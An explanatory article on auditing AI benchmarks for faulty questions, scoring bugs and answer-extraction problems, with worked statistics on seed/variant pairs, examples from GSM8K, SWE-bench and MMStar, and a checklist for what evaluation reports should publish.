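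Some of the verdicts are debatable. One multiple-choice question asks for the factors of 36 − 9*x*², and three of the four options multiply out to that expression. The reviewer called the answer key wrong because the question doesn't ask for a complete factorisation, but many teachers would consider that requirement implied.

A valid question can also produce a negative correlation. If a benchmark tests two skills, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, valid questions about the weaker skill may look faulty. None of the three statistics detected all 88 known faults in GSM8K.

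### How DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second

Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest on GSM8K before revision and in second place afterwards. They estimate that about 5% of questions are invalid. Stanford AI Lab's summary gives this as 88 questions, but 88 of 997 is 8.8%.

By the distortion formula, if 5% of the questions are invalid, they can lower a score by at most 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore only have overtaken models that already had similar scores. Its jump in rank is a good reason not to rank models on small score differences, but it does not mean that the original benchmark gave a strong model a low score.

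Scoring errors may also have contributed. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions together with sample responses, and people checked its verdicts. About 30 of the questions had a problem, and in about 28 of those the problem was the scoring. For example, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that usually writes prices with two decimals could lose many marks on valid questions.

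The paper reports 98% precision for o1. With about 30 faulty questions, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97%, so the 98% is probably an average over several runs.

### A worked example with seeds and variants

When every variant has a seed, an auditor can compare the two patterns. The table shows invented results for five models, from the strongest (A) to the weakest (E). The first mark in each cell is for the seed and the second for the variant. The percentages are each model's accuracy on all the variants.

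| Pair | A (95%) | B (90%) | C (80%) | D (65%) | E (50%) | Item-total correlation of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✗ | ✗✗ | +0.91 |
| 2 | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | ✓✓ | ✗✓ | −0.91 |
| 3 | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | ✓✗ | undefined |
| 4 | ✗✗ | ✗✗ | ✗✗ | ✗✗ | ✗✗ | undefined |

In pair 1, only the weaker models fail the variant, which seems slightly harder than the seed. In pair 2, the three best models fail the variant and the two worst pass, which suggests that the variant is bad. The pizza question for 235 people would produce this pattern if its answer key gave a fractional number of pizzas. A careful model would round up and be marked wrong, while a weaker one might only divide and multiply, which would match the key. The results on the seed look normal, so the rewriting probably introduced the fault.

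The variants in pairs 1 and 2 are also negatively correlated with each other. No model solves both and none fails both, so *ad* − *bc* is 0 − 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.24.

Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. If two of the five passed a variant and success had nothing to do with ability, those two would be the weakest models one time in ten. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The rewriting studies described earlier used far fewer (13 for RePro, 16 for VeRA and 18 for MATH-Perturb), so the method could help their reviewers decide which questions to read first but could not replace reading them.

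If a template's question is about the wrong quantity, models will tend to pass or fail all ten of its variants together. The variants then correlate strongly with one another, which raises their average correlations and can hide the fault, so an auditor should compare each variant only with questions from other templates.

### Questions that every model fails

The correlations for pairs 3 and 4 are undefined because all five results on the variant are the same. In pair 3, the variant may have a wrong key, but it may also be much harder than the seed, or all five models may have memorised the seed. In pair 4, the problem may be very hard, or the variant may have inherited a fault from the seed. An auditor cannot tell from the marks alone which explanation is right.

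*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 programming tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers read each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%), most often tests that reject correct code. Deleting every task that o3 struggled with would also have removed the other 56, in which the engineers found no such flaws.

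The models' answers are more informative than their scores. If five models fail a variant with five different answers, the question may be hard or ambiguous, but if all five give the same answer, the likely problem is the answer key.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used this signal to audit MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. They tested three models and flagged the 134 questions (8.9%) on which all the readable answers matched one another but not the answer key.

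When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the researchers call the question a candidate, not an error, because models often make the same mistake. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. This fell to 26% or 27% when the researchers shuffled the results so that they were comparing answers to different questions. Agreement is therefore a reason to read a question, but people still have to decide whether the key is wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence on yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

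Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use a different test for multiple-choice questions. They replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and send the questions that models still miss to a human reviewer. They warn that the replacement itself can cause a failure. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a classic property of computer security, each of the three substituted cities is a defensible answer, even if the original key was correct.

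### Rewrites that never reach the model

Audit software can also have bugs. An earlier version of the MMStar program copied answer keys into the record of the models' answers, which hid most of the disagreements, so the program found 12 unanimous conflicts instead of 134. Someone who saw only the 12 would have had no reason to suspect a bug and might have concluded that the benchmark was unusually clean.

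Li, Fan and Zhuang listed such faults from their own work in *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026). They had tested two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on rewritten questions from five safety benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. This self-audit covers one project, so it shows that these faults occur in practice but not how common they are.

One of the rewrites changed the labels on the answer options. The code saved the new label style, but the program that wrote the scorer's prompts never read it, so every prompt for TruthfulQA and for BBQ, a test of social bias, was identical to the original. A rewrite that silently changes nothing makes a model look perfectly stable, because the model is answering the same question twice.

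The researchers had already fixed this bug in an older prompt-writing program. When they compared prompts from that program, only 0.2% of the TruthfulQA prompts and 1.8% of the BBQ prompts were unchanged. The check was sound, but the scorer no longer used those prompts.

Silent no-ops can also affect only some of the variants. One of the rewriting rules changed a sentence only if it contained certain phrases, and it left 57% to 93% of questions untouched. If a share *s* of the variants are silent no-ops and the rest are valid and otherwise typical, then

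measured drop = (1 − s) × true drop

Li and colleagues propose a checklist that accepts a no-op rate of up to 20%. This is too lenient for measuring a drop, since a true drop of 10 points could appear as 8. Identical prompts are easy to count and then remove or label, as VeRA did with its 11 fallbacks.

A scoring fault can produce the same false stability even when the rewrite reaches the model. For ToxiGen, a benchmark in which models classify statements as toxic or not, the scorer compared the probabilities of the two labels. But it retrieved only the 50 most likely next tokens, which usually included neither label. The scorer then defaulted to the more common class, so rewording did not change the score at all. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing another, and found it only by inspecting the probabilities.

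A stable score also means little if the model is guessing. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 34% on BBQ, where each question has three options, and its score did not change when the researchers paraphrased the questions or swapped the demographic groups in them. A model that picks an option without understanding the question could produce the same result.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

Scoring programs often use a fixed text pattern to find the answer in a response. In the first version of the project by Li and colleagues, the pattern found an answer in only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's responses to TruthfulQA. The program marked the other 56% wrong, so the model could not have scored above 44% even if all its answers had been correct.

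A low extraction rate need not distort the measured drop in accuracy if it is the same for seeds and variants, but rewriting a question can change how a model phrases its answer, and so whether the scorer can extract it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on both sets. If the scorer can extract an answer from 95% of responses to the seeds and 85% of responses to the variants, and marks the rest wrong, the measured accuracies are 76% and 68%. This produces a false drop of 8 points even though every question is valid.

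The MMStar audit shows how much changing a question can affect answer extraction. When the researchers removed the images, the share of answers from OpenAI's gpt-5-nano that the scorer could not read rose from 10.3% to 67.5%. For another model, it rose only from zero to 1.1%. Some of the unreadable responses were probably sensible objections that there was no image.

Degtiarev and colleagues left unreadable answers out of the vote on each question instead of counting them as wrong. This avoids recording errors the model may not have made, but it can favour a model that gives a readable answer only when it is confident. *Auditing the Audit* says in an appendix that the first version of that project also excluded pairs with an unreadable response, which conflicts with the paper's main account. Excluding unreadable answers can give a very different drop in accuracy from counting them as wrong,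 so readers need to know which rule the evaluator applied.

Li and colleagues later compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option. This solves the extraction problem because it always yields an answer, but the model can no longer produce reasoning before its answer or an objection to the question.

### Keeping seeds and variants paired

Each variant belongs with a seed, and a model that solves one will usually solve the other. An evaluator who ignores this and treats the two sets as unrelated will usually get error bars that are too wide. Suppose a model answers 500 pairs with these results:

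| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 370 | 30 |
| Seed wrong | 10 | 90 |

The model solves 400 seeds (80%) and 380 variants (76%), a drop of 4 points. Only the 40 pairs with different results bear on the drop. With *lost* for the share of pairs in which only the seed is right (6%) and *gained* for the share in which only the variant is right (2%),

standard error = √((lost + gained − drop²) / n)

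This standard error is 1.25 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 6.5 points. Treating the two sets as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval from −1.1 to 9.1, which includes zero.

Many evaluators calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing questions at random from the test set thousands of times and measuring how much the result varies. Li and colleagues found that their program drew the original and rewritten questions separately. The correct method is to draw seed questions and include all the variants of each one drawn.

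Their evidence for the size of the effect is weak. They measured how strongly a model responded to changes in meaning compared with changes in wording. For a Llama model that they later dropped from the study, this ratio was about 9.5, with an interval 26.4 wide. They do not directly compare this result with one from the corrected method for the same model. The statistical argument does not depend on this example.

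### What a report should publish

Most of these faults leave no trace in a table of accuracies, so a report on a rewriting test should include enough detail for readers to look for them:

- The exact prompts sent to the model for each seed and variant, and the share that were identical. The evaluator should record them at the point of sending, since a separate program may build them differently.
- The extraction rate for each model, separately for seeds and variants, and the rule for scoring unreadable responses.
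- The paired results, as in the four counts above, with an interval that keeps each seed and its variants together. If possible, the report should also include the results for every question.
- An audit of a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. The reviewers should not know which is which.

The last item matters because a pass can also be wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter, citing the software's release notes. An audit of failures alone would have missed these tasks.

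Tests can also be too easy to pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks. For 9.4% of them, the problem that human reviewers chose most often was a test that could accept an incomplete solution. In a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, the figure was 4.1%.

Suppose a model passes 450 of 500 variants. Reviewers read all 50 failures and a random 100 of the passes, and find 20 invalid variants among the failures and two among the passes. Two in 100 suggests about nine invalid variants among all 450 passes, so roughly 29 in the whole set. In the distortion formula, the invalid rate *e* is then about 5.8%, and *g*, the share of invalid variants on which the model matched the key, is about 31%. Reading only the failures would have put *e* at 4% and given no estimate of *g*.

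The estimate of the invalid rate is still rough. With two faults in 100 passes, the 95% interval for the number of faulty passes is about 1 to 32, which puts the invalid rate between 4% and 10%. Across that range, the model's accuracy on valid variants varies only from 93% to 94%. The seeds need the same audit.

Li and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish a log of every bug they find, with the result before and after each repair. Six of the seven bugs Li and colleagues describe were already in their old code, and the seventh came from a repair. A log would show readers how much each repair changed the result and whether anyone had checked that it didn't cause a new bug.
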